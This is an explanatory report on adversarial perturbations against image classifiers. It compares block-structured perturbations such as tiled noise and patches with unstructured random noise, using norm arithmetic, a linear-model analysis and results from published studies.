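# Chunked adversarial perturbations compared with unstructured noise against image classifiers

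## What is a chunked perturbation, and what is it compared with?

A chunked perturbation changes whole blocks of neighbouring pixels in a digital image together, while unstructured noise changes every pixel value by its own random amount. Researchers use both to test image classifiers, the programs that assign a picture to a category such as "tiger cat" or "lifeboat". Most modern classifiers give the same answer when faint random noise covers a picture, but many give a different one when an attacker fills one small block with colours chosen to exploit the way the classifier responds. These two tests differ in more than the shape of the change, so the contrast alone does not show that the block shape causes the errors.

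### Images, classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, commonly take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each of the 50,176 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value, so the list has 150,528 entries. Image files store each entry as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the range runs from 0 to 1. A change of 8/255 is therefore eight brightness steps. Many experiments use the smaller images of CIFAR-10, which measure 32 by 32 pixels, have 3,072 values each and fall into ten categories.

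The classifier is a function from this list to one probability per category, and its answer is the category with the highest probability. A second function, the loss, measures how wrong the answer is, and it falls as the probability of the correct category rises. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is another list of 150,528 numbers, one slope for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. Training computes slopes for the network's internal weights instead and uses them to adjust the weights. An attacker uses the pixel slopes to change the image while keeping the weights fixed.

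An adversarial example is a picture that someone has adjusted in this way until the classifier gets it wrong. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives the usual formal definition. For an image x with correct class c\*, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ, of size at most ε, such that the classifier's top class for x + δ is not c\*. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) adds that every value of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1, since otherwise the result is not a displayable image. This attack is untargeted, because any wrong class will do. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class, which is harder.

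Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe one of the simplest recipes, the fast gradient sign method. For a target class t it computes

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇loss(x, t)).

The attacker uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value and moves all 150,528 values at once, each by ε in the direction that lowers the loss for the target class. The untargeted version moves each value in the direction that raises the loss for the correct class. Stronger methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

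All of this requires the gradient, which not every attacker can get. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, though the architecture and weights are enough to compute a gradient. A black-box attacker may be able to submit images and read the outputs, but knows nothing else about the model. Gray-box attackers fall in between and may, for example, know the architecture but not the weights. Black-box attackers can still optimise by trying a change, checking the returned probabilities, keeping what helped and repeating. The efficiency of such an attack is usually measured by the number of queries it uses. Unstructured noise needs neither kind of access, because the experimenter draws it without using the classifier.

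The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of images the classifier got right at first but gets wrong after the perturbation. A low score does not prove that the classifier is robust. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* points out that the share of images that survive a set of attacks is only an upper bound on true robustness, since a stronger attack might break some of them. Random noise is about the weakest attack available, so a classifier that survives it may still have many adversarial examples nearby.

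### Three ways to measure size

A perturbation's budget, ε, is the limit on its size, and it is defined only once a way of measuring size is chosen. Carlini and Wagner describe the three common measures, all from a family called Lp norms.

The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, each value may move by up to eight brightness steps. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* describes this as the most common setting for CIFAR images. The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, √(Σδᵢ²), so it grows with both the number of values changed and the size of each change. The L0 size is the number of pixels or values changed, regardless of how much they changed. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs. Others count individual colour values, which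 can triple the figure for the same perturbation. The L0 size of a solid block is its area.

If a perturbation changes k values by the same amount c, its L-infinity size is c and its L2 size is c√k.

These norms are conventions. Carlini and Wagner say that none of them is a perfect measure of what a person would notice. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) calls Lp budgets the most widely studied measure, but also lists work on rotations, colour shifts and occlusions, which the norms describe poorly. The choice of norm also shapes the perturbation. Kazemi and Kerdreux (2021), in *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method*, observe that optimising under different norms produces perturbations with visibly different structure. An L-infinity budget gives the attacker no reason to leave any pixel unchanged, so the optimised change spreads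 over the whole picture, while an L0 budget confines it to a few pixels.

### Two different things called chunked

"Chunked" is not an established term in this field. It could describe either of two kinds of perturbation, which have little in common except that both change neighbouring pixels together.

One kind of chunked perturbation is tiled noise. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, divide the image into equal square tiles and flip a fair coin for each tile to decide whether to add +ε or −ε to it. The noise covers the whole image but is constant within each tile. A 224 by 224 image with tiles of 16 by 16 pixels needs 196 coin flips, or 588 if each colour gets its own flip, compared with 150,528 if every pixel gets a separate flip for each colour.

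The other is a localised block, which most authors call a patch. It leaves nearly all of the image alone and changes one small region a great deal. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, write it with a mask m, a list of zeros and ones with ones only inside the block:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Outside the block the original picture survives unchanged, and inside it the new values replace the old ones. Tiled noise, by contrast, adds a small offset and leaves the picture underneath visible. Replacement has an odd consequence for measurement, which is that the L2 size of a patch depends on what it covers. A black patch on a black background has size zero.

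A third body of work studies structured, or group-sparse, attacks. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (2018) slides an r by r pixel mask over the image in steps of S pixels and treats each mask position as a group. The groups form a grid when S equals r and overlap when S is smaller. The attack includes a penalty that favours using few groups. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) instead limits the perturbation's "group L0" size, which is the number of groups needed to cover it. A perturbation of size 1 might contain 256 pixels, so this size is not comparable with an ordinary L0 count. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) handles single colour values, whole pixels and groups of pixels in one method. Researchers now divide the subject in roughly the same way.

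In this report, "unstructured" describes only how a perturbation is arranged, and "optimised" means that the classifier was used to create it. *First line of defense* (2024) uses "structured" differently, calling adversarial noise structured because it is optimised and random noise unstructured because it is not. In that usage, a gradient-sign perturbation is structured even though each pixel is changed separately, and randomly tiled noise is unstructured even though it consists of blocks.

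### Three choices that usually change together

Image perturbations can differ in three ways. Their values can be random or optimised, they can be independent from pixel to pixel or arranged in blocks, and the total change can be small or large. This gives eight combinations. The popular contrast between a "targeted block" and "minor noise" compares an optimised, concentrated, large change with a random, unstructured, small one, so the two differ in all three ways. If the classifier fails on the first and survives the second, the cause could be any of these differences or a combination of them. The result is valid, but it cannot show what the block structure contributed.

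The word "targeted" can also introduce a fourth difference, in what counts as success. In everyday speech it means aimed, but in this literature it means aimed at one particular wrong class. If an experimenter requires the block to produce a chosen class but counts any error as a success for the noise, the test is harder for the block.

Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, isolates the first choice by comparing optimised perturbations with random ones of the same magnitude on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. At equal L-infinity size, the optimised perturbations caused far more errors, and the gap closed only when ε was large. The test gave random noise an advantage, because he drew up to 700,000 random perturbations per image and counted a failure if even one of them fooled the network. This is a crude search rather than a single random sample, so any statement about random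 perturbations should include the number of tries.

Even this comparison does not fully control for spatial arrangement. Meunier and colleagues, citing Ilyas and colleagues, note that gradient values for nearby pixels are correlated. A perturbation that follows the gradient will therefore tend to have some spatial pattern, even if the attacker did not impose one.

Tiled noise tests the second choice unusually cleanly. If one experimenter flips a coin for every pixel value and another flips one for every tile, and both use the same ε, the two random perturbations have the same L-infinity, L2 and L0 sizes (ignoring values that hit the ends of the valid range) and differ only in arrangement. The surprisingly high success rate that Meunier and colleagues report for single random draws of tiled noise is therefore direct evidence about the effect of structure.

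In *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) varied the arrangement of pixels in optimised perturbations. They used the same evolutionary search, with at most 30,000 queries per image, to alter 4, 9 or 16 pixels, either scattered anywhere or joined into a row, column, diagonal or square patch. On a 224 by 224 input, 16 pixels are about 0.03% of the area. With the pixel count fixed, packing the pixels together was not always an advantage. Scattered pixels did better against ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, while square patches did better against ALIGN, a model that matches images with text.

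Patches did better against ALIGN because the search found successful ones more easily within its query limit, not because they can cause errors that scattered pixels cannot. Botocan and colleagues let the scattered pixels go anywhere, including into the shape of a patch, so a perfect search would do at least as well with scattered pixels as with a patch. The patch search also had fewer numbers to choose, 50 for 16 pixels against 80 for the scattered version. The L2 size was not fixed in this experiment, since each chosen pixel could take any colour.

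### What an equal budget looks like

Comparisons leave the third choice, size, uncontrolled most often, and an example shows how much it matters. Noise that moves every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by exactly 8/255, up or down at random, has an L2 size of (8/255) × √150,528, or about 12.2. For a change confined to a single square block with sides of s pixels to have the same L2 size, each of the block's 3s² values must move by (8 × 224/s)/255, which is 1,792/s brightness steps.

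| Where the change goes | Share of the area | Change per value for an L2 size of 12.2 | L2 size if each value moves 8/255 | L2 size if each value moves the full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 100% | 8/255 | 12.2 | 388 |
| 50 × 50 block | 4.98% | 36/255 | 2.7 | 86.6 |
| 25 × 25 block | 1.25% | 72/255 | 1.4 | 43.3 |
| 10 × 10 block | 0.20% | 179/255 | 0.5 | 17.3 |

Halving the side of the block doubles the change needed per value. A 7 by 7 block would need a change of 256 steps, but a value can change by at most 255, so no block that small can match the noise. The largest possible change is often smaller than 255. A mid-grey pixel can move by only about 127 steps in either direction, so on a grey background even the 10 by 10 block can't match the noise.

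The table also shows that perturbations matched in one norm can be unequal in another. If both have an L-infinity size of 8/255, the 50 by 50 block has less than a quarter of the noise's L2 size, which is a severe handicap. Matching their L2 sizes instead means the block changes each value it covers by four and a half times as much as the noise does, making the block much easier to see. An "equal budget" is therefore always equal in some particular norm. L2 is probably the fairer choice for studying the effect of concentration, because it fixes the total and lets the arrangement vary.

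The noise also needs an exact description. "Noise of 8/255" sometimes means that each value moves by a random amount between −8/255 and +8/255, which gives an L2 size of only about 7.0, smaller by a factor of √3 than if every value moved by the full 8/255. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) trains CIFAR-10 networks on two types of noise, one with a limit a on each value and the other with a limit b on Euclidean length. It pairs a = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 with b = 3.2, 16 and 32 so that the average Euclidean sizes roughly match. The pairing follows from the same arithmetic, since uniform noise on 3,072 values has a typical length of a × √(3,072/3), or 32a.

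Patch attacks rarely observe any such limit. The last column of the table gives the maximum L2 size of the perturbation when a patch may replace pixels with any valid value. This is about seven times the L2 size of the 8/255 noise for a 50 by 50 block, and three and a half times for a 25 by 25 block. Real patches fall below this maximum because few pixels change from one end of the range to the other, but their L2 size can still be several times that of the noise. In some experiments, Karmon and colleagues also let values inside the block leave the 0-to-1 range. They limited only the block's area, to about 2% of the picture, so the perturbation has no L2 limit to compare with that of the noise.

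## Why does unstructured random noise do so little damage?

Random noise does little damage because its effects on a classifier mostly cancel out. Changes to some pixels push the classifier towards the right answer and changes to others push it towards a wrong one, and these effects nearly balance across the image's 150,528 values. An attacker who knows the gradient can make every change push in the same direction. For a linear classifier, it is possible to calculate exactly how large this advantage is and how much of it the attacker loses by changing only one block.

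### The linear case

Suppose a classifier compares the correct class with one rival by computing a score,

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

and answers correctly whenever the score is positive. Here d is the number of values in the image and w is a fixed list of weights, which is also the gradient of the score. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of all the products wᵢδᵢ. If δ has L2 size r, this equals

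r × ‖w‖ × cos θ,

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w and θ is the angle between δ and w.

The best perturbation points opposite to w, so cos θ is −1 and the score falls by r‖w‖. For any d perpendicular directions that include the direction of w, the squared cosines between a perturbation δ and those directions add up to 1. A random δ is equally likely to point in any direction, so its squared cosine with w averages 1/d, and it typically changes the score by r‖w‖/√d. The optimised perturbation therefore changes the score √d times as much as a typical random one of the same L2 size. For a 224 by 224 colour image √d is about 388, and for a CIFAR-10 image it is about 55.

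Suppose an attacker can change the classifier's answer for some photograph with a perturbation of L2 size 0.5. Noise that moves every value up or down by 8/255 has an L2 size of 12.2, which is 24 times larger, but it typically moves the score only as far as an optimised perturbation of size 0.031 would. To change the answer, the noise would have to move the score about 16 times further than usual. Trying many random draws helps very little, because their effects follow a bell curve and very strong draws are rare. The best of 700,000 draws, the number Rossolini used, is only about 4.7 times as strong as a typical one.

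*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves that, for linear classifiers, the gap between robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial perturbations grows with √d, where d is the input dimension. It also gives a toy example of a classifier that is accurate but fragile. Every image contains one line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount a in the vertical images and darker by a in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier cannot learn the line's orientation, but it can add up all the pixels and classify every image correctly from the slight difference in brightness.

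If these are greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels and a is 0.001, an attacker can reverse the classifier's answer by shifting every pixel by 0.001, a quarter of one brightness step. Noise that shifts each pixel up or down at random would need shifts of 57 steps to have as large a typical effect, ignoring the limits on valid pixel values. Fawzi and colleagues attribute the fragility to the classifier being too inflexible for the task. In a four-pixel version, a quadratic classifier can use the line's orientation, and the smallest perturbation that fools it visibly changes the line.

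An L-infinity budget of ε limits each value separately, and the gap then depends on how the weights are distributed. The best attack is the gradient-sign step, whose effect is ε × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|). Noise that moves every value up or down by ε at random has a typical effect of ε‖w‖. If all the weights have the same magnitude, the ratio of the attack's effect to the noise's is again √d. If only one weight is nonzero, the ratio is 1, and noise is as strong as the attack but pushes the wrong way half the time. For Gaussian weights, the ratio is √(2d/π), or about 310 for the larger image. So at equal ε, the attack is stronger than noise because the classifier combines weak evidence from many pixels.

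### Confining the optimised perturbation to a block

An attacker who can change only one block, with an L2 budget of r, can achieve an effect of at most r‖w_B‖, where w_B is the part of w inside the block. If the squared weights are spread evenly over the image, a block with m of the d values contains m/d of their sum, so the largest effect is r‖w‖√(m/d). This is √m times the typical effect of random noise with the same L2 norm.

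With an L-infinity budget, the block's effect is ε times the sum of the |wᵢ| inside it. This sum is proportional to m instead of √m, so the effect falls faster as the block shrinks. The table assumes that energy is spread evenly and, in its last column, that the weights are Gaussian.

| Perturbation of a 224 × 224 colour image | Values changed | Effect at equal L2 size | Effect at equal ε |
|---|---|---|---|
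| Typical random noise, whole image | 150,528 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimised, 10 × 10 block | 300 | 17 | 0.6 |
| Optimised, 25 × 25 block | 1,875 | 43 | 3.9 |
| Optimised, 50 × 50 block | 7,500 | 87 | 15 |
| Optimised, whole image | 150,528 | 388 | 310 |

At equal L2 size, an optimised 50 by 50 block is about 87 times as strong as a typical random draw, and a perturbation optimised over the whole image is about 4.5 times as strong as the block. At equal ε, the block is only about 15 times as strong as the noise (27 times if the noise is uniform between −ε and +ε). It has about 5% of the effect of the full optimised perturbation, which matches its share of the image area. An optimised block smaller than about 13 by 13 has less effect than random noise over the whole image at the same ε, because it changes too few values to make up for the noise's larger area.

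In this model, all of the advantage over noise comes from optimisation, and concentrating the change in a block reduces that advantage. In the toy example with the lines, an attacker restricted to a 50 by 50 block has to change each pixel by about five brightness steps instead of a quarter of one, which is 20 times the change per pixel and 4.5 times the L2 size.

Confining a perturbation to one block requires a smaller increase in L2 size if the block holds more than its share of the gradient's energy. A block that covers 5% of the image but holds a quarter of the energy has half the effect of the full perturbation at equal L2 size, compared with 22% if the energy were spread evenly. Real classifiers are more sensitive in some places than others, so an attacker who can choose the block's position benefits. Sixteen blocks of 56 by 56 pixels exactly cover a 224 by 224 image, so at least one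 of them must hold one sixteenth of the energy or more. An attacker who finds that block can match the full perturbation's effect with at most four times its L2 size. An even spread is the worst case for this attacker, because then no block holds more than one sixteenth. No block can beat the best whole-image perturbation at equal L2 size, since even a block with all of the energy would only match it.

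Patch attacks are also usually allowed to exceed the per-pixel limit. A pixel at brightness v can rise by 1 − v or fall by v. If the direction the attacker needs is independent of the pixel's brightness, the available change averages half the full range, which is about 16 times 8/255. In the linear model, a 50 by 50 patch with any valid colours has about 80% of the effect of a whole-image attack at 8/255, and about 245 times the typical effect of random noise at 8/255. A 56 by 56 patch would equal the whole-image attack. Real networks are far from linear over changes this large, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that much of a patch's strength comes from the size of the change it is allowed to make.

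### Networks with curved boundaries

Deep networks are not linear, and the boundary between two classes in image space can bend. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much the boundary can bend before the argument fails. They study semi-random noise. Someone draws m noise patterns at random, each covering the whole image, and the attacker may add them together in any proportions. The set of all mixtures is a random subspace of dimension m. The attacker can adjust only the strength and sign of a single noise pattern when m is 1, but can use any perturbation when m equals d, as in an ordinary attack.

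Their result concerns the smallest perturbation in the subspace that changes the classifier's answer. Its L2 size is close to

√(d/m) × ‖r\*‖,

where ‖r\*‖ is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer when nothing restricts the attacker. With m at 1% of d, the attacker needs about ten times the unrestricted size, which may still be too faint to see. Noise that is "overwhelmingly random and only mildly adversarial", in the authors' words, can therefore still fool a fragile classifier.

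For linear classifiers, the theorem has explicit error bounds, which are tight unless m is small. With 1,000 classes, 150,528 values and m = 7,500, the factor is within about 4% of 4.5 with probability at least 98%. The bounds are much looser when m is 1, because individual random directions vary a lot in how well they line up with w.

For other classifiers the theorem requires the boundary to be nearly flat. To measure the curvature of the boundary between two classes, Fawzi and colleagues take each point on it and fit the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. The curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest of these balls. For the law to hold up to modest constants, the curvature times the image's distance from the boundary must be at most about 0.2 × m/d. If m/d is 5%, every ball's radius must be at least about 100 times that distance. For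 a single random direction in an ImageNet-sized image, it must be more than 750,000 times that distance. The condition applies to each pair of classes separately, so it permits sharp corners where several classes meet, and it ignores classes whose boundaries are far away.

The law was tested on four image classifiers, with a new random subspace for each of 1,000 images. The test compared √(d/m) with the ratio of the size of the smallest fooling perturbation in the subspace to that of the smallest one overall. The average ratio was within 10% of the prediction in every case, for m from d/4 to d/100. For VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, it was 2% above the prediction at m = d/16 and 4% above at m = d/100. The ratio varied more between images for the small networks, with a standard deviation of 34% for digit images at the smallest m.

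This is good evidence for the law over that range, but less direct evidence for flat boundaries. The curvature could not be computed in so many dimensions, so it was estimated from two-dimensional slices through the boundaries near a few images, which looked almost straight. The estimates satisfied the theorem's condition for m as small as a thousandth of d. For pure random noise on an ImageNet image, m is less than a hundred-thousandth of d, well below the range either check covers.

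A pixel block is also a subspace, but not a random one. It contains every perturbation that changes only values inside the block. For a linear classifier, the exact formula behind the theorem still applies, because it holds for any subspace. The size of the perturbation an attacker needs depends on how much of w lies in the subspace. A random subspace almost always contains close to m/d of w's energy, whereas a block may contain much more or much less. The two kinds of perturbation also look different. In a random subspace of 7,500 dimensions, the attacker's changes are faint and cover the whole picture, while a block perturbation of the same L2 size is confined to 5% of it.

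Fawzi and colleagues also tested a subspace that was not fully random, built from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes, with about one pattern for every 228 image values. Adding a mixture of these patterns to a photograph made the network misclassify it, though the picture looked unchanged. They suggest that the law holds approximately when a subspace has similar statistics to a random one. However, a single photograph shows only that structured patterns can work, and scattered words are closer to a random subspace than a single block is.

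### Random noise several times larger than the attack

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* compares random noise with a successful attack on the same image. The paper divides CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trains a small convolutional network on each. For every correctly classified image, it follows the gradient in a straight line, trying 256 step lengths up to an L2 size of 5, and records the shortest one that changes the predicted class. It then draws 2,000 random perturbations, scales them to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times that length, and counts the image as fooled if any of the 2,000 works. It does the same with Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and with German traffic signs. For ImageNet, it uses two networks that others had trained on all 1,000 classes.

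| Images | Fooled by the attack | Fooled by noise at 2× its size | At 5× | At 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | near 0 | near 0 | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | near 0 | near 0 | 1.4% |

The noise columns count only images on which the attack had succeeded, and the first three rows are medians over several two-class problems. For CIFAR-10, noise five times larger than the attack typically fooled the classifier on fewer than 5% of images, although the figure reached about 17% for aeroplanes against trucks. These figures overstate how often noise works, because an image counted as fooled if any one of 2,000 random draws succeeded. For one cat image that was fooled at ten times the attack's size, only 83 of the 2,000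 draws worked, and for one aeroplane image only 4 did. The noise changed some of the cat image's pixel values by more than the full range from black to white.

The linear argument correctly predicts that noise should matter less in larger images. It does not predict the sizes of these numbers, though. The paper proves that if an image lies at distance D from a flat boundary, and the noise is uniform in a ball of radius R around it, the chance that one draw crosses the boundary is at most

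½ × (1 − D²/R²)^(d/2).

With CIFAR-10's 3,072 values and noise ten times as large as the distance to a flat boundary, each draw has about a one in ten million chance of crossing it, so 2,000 draws should fool the classifier on at most one image in 5,000. In the experiment, they fooled it on 40%. This is probably partly because the attack searched along a single line, so its length is only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. If the nearest crossing were at about 60% of that length, a flat boundary could explain a failure rate of this order. Curved boundaries may also contribute. If the attack did overestimate the distance, the noise was even larger relative to the smallest possible attack than the table suggests, which makes its low success rate at smaller multiples more striking.

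Noise is harmless only to images that lie some distance from the decision boundary. The same paper analyses an artificial problem in which two classes fill the two halves of a ball and meet along the flat face. In high dimensions nearly all of the points lie close to that face, so the probability that random noise changes the classification does not shrink as the dimension grows. If a gap of fixed width separates the halves, that probability falls exponentially with the dimension. An attacker can still cross a narrow gap easily.

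Random noise rarely points in the directions that cause errors, so it is a weak attack, and training on it is a poor defense. Adding mild noise (up to 0.1 per value) to the CIFAR-10 training images changed little. With noise of up to 1.0 per value, accuracy at telling ships from trucks fell from 95.8% to 74.6%, while the share of correctly classified images that the adversarial attack could fool fell from 78% to 62%. For cars against birds, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 88.4%, and the attack's success rate rose from 86% to 99%.

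### Degrees between noise and attack

Rossolini measures how often a classifier fails on perturbations between pure noise and a successful attack. To make them, Rossolini scales the attack's direction v to length 1, multiplies it by a number κ, adds independent Gaussian noise to every value, and rescales the result to the size of the original attack. If κ is 0, the result is pure noise, and as κ grows the samples approach the attack. Rossolini defines the directional perturbation risk as the share of these samples that the classifier gets wrong.

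For L2 perturbations, the typical cosine between a sample and the attack direction is about κ/√(d + κ²), which puts κ on the same scale as in the linear model. He suggests κ = d^¼, about 20 for ImageNet, where the cosine is only 0.05 and the samples are still mostly noise. If the energy of the best whole-image perturbation is spread evenly, the best perturbation of a 50 by 50 block has a cosine of 0.22 with it, which corresponds to a κ of about 89. He did not test blocks, but by this measure an optimised block is far from being noise.

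He tested 2,000 ImageNet images with several attacks, including 20-step projected gradient descent (PGD). With an L2 size of 1.0, PGD fooled ResNet-50 on 99.9% of images, yet at κ = 20 only 5.3% of the samples around its perturbations caused an error. For a quarter of the samples to cause an error, κ had to reach 68, a cosine of 0.17. For ViT-B, a vision transformer, it had to reach 116. His L-infinity results show a wider gap, but they put the noise at a disadvantage because he rescales each Gaussian sample until its largest value reaches ε, which leaves the typical value at less than a quarter of ε.

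The one-step fast gradient sign method fooled ResNet-50 on 80.1% of images, less often than PGD, but its directions tolerated more noise. They caused errors in 11.7% of samples at κ = 20 and in a quarter at κ = 39. If the boundaries were flat, a longer search along the gradient would not find a direction that tolerates less noise. PGD evidently finds some errors that depend on the network's curvature, and those are the ones that a little noise can undo. Rossolini cites the 2016 paper by Fawzi and colleagues for the claim that adversarial directions often exploit highly curved parts of the boundary, but that paper found boundaries with little curvature away from the corners. His own comparison of attacks supports the claim better.

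He also looked at which images fail when the samples are close to pure noise. At κ = 5, the high-risk images were mostly ones the network had originally classified with low confidence, while confident predictions almost never failed. They began to fail in large numbers only at a κ of 50 or more.

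## Does random noise do more damage when it comes in blocks?

At the same ε, random noise usually does more damage to a standard classifier when blocks of neighbouring pixels change together than when every value changes separately. Some block sizes do more damage than others.

### A single draw of tiled noise

Meunier and colleagues added one random pattern of tiled noise to each ImageNet picture and ran the classifier once on the result. They tested three convolutional networks (InceptionV3, ResNet50 and VGG16bn) and varied the number of tiles. They set ε to 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1, or about 3, 8, 13 and 26 brightness steps.

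They call the success rate at ε = 0.05 "quite high", and another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how high. A query-based attack that starts from nearly random tiled noise, with 30 tiles per side, fooled VGG16bn on 99.5% of the images at ε = 0.05, and half of its successes took two queries or fewer. If those two queries amounted to two random draws, a single draw would fool VGG16bn on about a quarter of the images or more. The median was 20 queries for both ResNet50 and InceptionV3, so single draws must succeed less often against those models.

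The same number of tiles did the most damage for all three networks and all four values of ε. The counts appear to be per side, since the same paper uses up to 32 tiles on images 32 pixels wide. InceptionV3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels and the other two networks take 224 by 224, so at the same count InceptionV3's tiles are a third wider in pixels. The most damaging tile width therefore seems to be a fixed fraction of the image width, although two image sizes are little evidence for a rule.

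Of the three networks, InceptionV3 resisted tiled noise best. Meunier and colleagues suggest this is because its layers run filters of several sizes in parallel, and a given tile size may disturb some of them less than others. This is only a guess, because the networks differ in many other ways.

Some images are much more vulnerable to tiled noise than others. In another test, Meunier and colleagues drew up to 10,000 random tiled patterns per image against InceptionV3, at ε = 0.05 and 30 tiles per side. Each tile could take any value between −ε and +ε, which makes the noise weaker than choosing −ε or +ε by coin flip. The search fooled 37.9% of the images, half of them within six draws, and never fooled the rest.

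### Why neighbouring pixels matter

The linear model shows how blocks can make noise stronger. Tiled noise shifts the score by

ε × Σ z_T W_T,

where the sum runs over the tiles, z_T is the coin flip for tile T (+1 or −1), and W_T is the sum of all the weights inside that tile. The average shift is zero. The flips are independent, so the cross terms between different tiles also average to zero, and the variance of the shift is

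ε² × Σ W_T².

With one value per tile this becomes ε² × Σ wᵢ², the result for unstructured noise.

The two differ because squaring W_T, the sum of a tile's weights, gives a different result from adding up the squared weights. If a tile has two weights and both are 1, W_T² is 4 and the sum of squares is 2. If the weights are 1 and −1, W_T² is 0 and the sum of squares is still 2. Moving pixels together therefore makes the noise more damaging where their weights agree in sign and less damaging where they disagree.

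For a tile with m values, let ρ be the average product of two different weights in the same tile, divided by the average squared weight. Tiled noise then has a typical effect

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

times that of unstructured noise with the same ε. An 8 by 8 tile has 64 values in each colour. If ρ is only 0.05, the factor is √4.15, or about 2.0, so the tiled noise is as strong as unstructured noise with twice the ε. At a ρ of 0.2 the factor is 3.7, and if all the weights in a tile are identical it reaches its maximum of 8. A slightly negative ρ of −0.01 reduces the factor to 0.6, and weights that alternate in sign like the squares of a chessboard reduce it to zero.

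Nearby gradient values in real networks are somewhat positively correlated, which is why Ilyas and colleagues proposed tiles. Tiling still recovers only a small part of the advantage an attacker gets from the gradient, which was about 310-fold at equal ε for Gaussian weights.

Positive correlation between neighbouring weights makes the factor rise with tile size, but there is a best tile size only if weights further apart are negatively correlated, so that the factor falls again. If they were uncorrelated, the factor would level off. Suppose the weights come in vertical bands 8 pixels wide, alternately +1 and −1, and the tiles line up with the bands. Tiles with sides of 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels give factors of 1, 2, 4 and 8, but a tile with sides of 16 covers one band of each sign and has no effect. Real weights are much less regular, so any peak would be lower and broader.

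There is some reason to expect cancellation over large areas. If one tile covers the whole picture, the noise just makes everything slightly brighter or darker. Photographs in a training set already vary in overall brightness, and a classifier that relied on it would do badly. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested a standard CIFAR-10 network that got 96.3% of unaltered images right and 94.9% of brightened ones, averaged over five degrees of brightening.

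The model therefore predicts that noise does the most damage when its tiles are larger than a pixel but smaller than the whole image, as in the ImageNet experiment. Meunier and colleagues did not calculate the tile sums for their networks, so the agreement is only qualitative.

### Stripes and bands

The same argument applies to any group of pixels that share a random sign. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, compared independent noise with stripes. For the independent noise, they moved each randomly chosen pixel value by +ε or −ε. For the stripes, they picked whole rows and gave each row a single random sign. They tested ten convolutional networks on 10,000 ImageNet images that all ten classified correctly without noise. The stripes had the higher average success rate throughout, and the gap widened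 as both kinds of noise covered more of the image.

A row of a 299 by 299 colour image contains 897 values, so even a slight positive correlation among the weights in each row gives the stripes an advantage. An average correlation of about 0.003 would double their typical effect.

In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) tested two kinds of procedural noise, which graphics programmers use to generate textures such as wood and marble. Perlin noise starts from random slopes at the points of a grid and interpolates smoothly between them. Co and colleagues passed this noise through a sine function, which turns the smooth hills into winding bands. Gabor noise adds up many copies of a small patch of waves at random positions. In both, neighbouring pixels mostly change in the same direction, although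 neither consists of square blocks.

They drew 1,000 random patterns of each kind and 10,000 patterns of unstructured noise, in which each value moved by +ε or −ε, and applied each pattern to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The limit ε was 16 brightness steps. The table shows how many of the photographs Inception v3 misclassified under a single pattern. Without noise, it misclassified 22.3%.

| Noise at ε = 16/255 | Weakest pattern | Median pattern | Strongest pattern |
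|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 26.0% | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| Gabor | 24.7% | 49.1% | 61.8% |
| Perlin | 26.4% | 57.7% | 73.2% |

Even if every photograph the network had misclassified stayed misclassified, the median Perlin pattern fooled it on about 46% of the photographs it had classified correctly, and the median unstructured pattern on about 6%. The unstructured noise changed every value by the full ε, which gives the largest L2 size that ε allows, so a larger total change can't explain why the other two kinds of noise did more damage.

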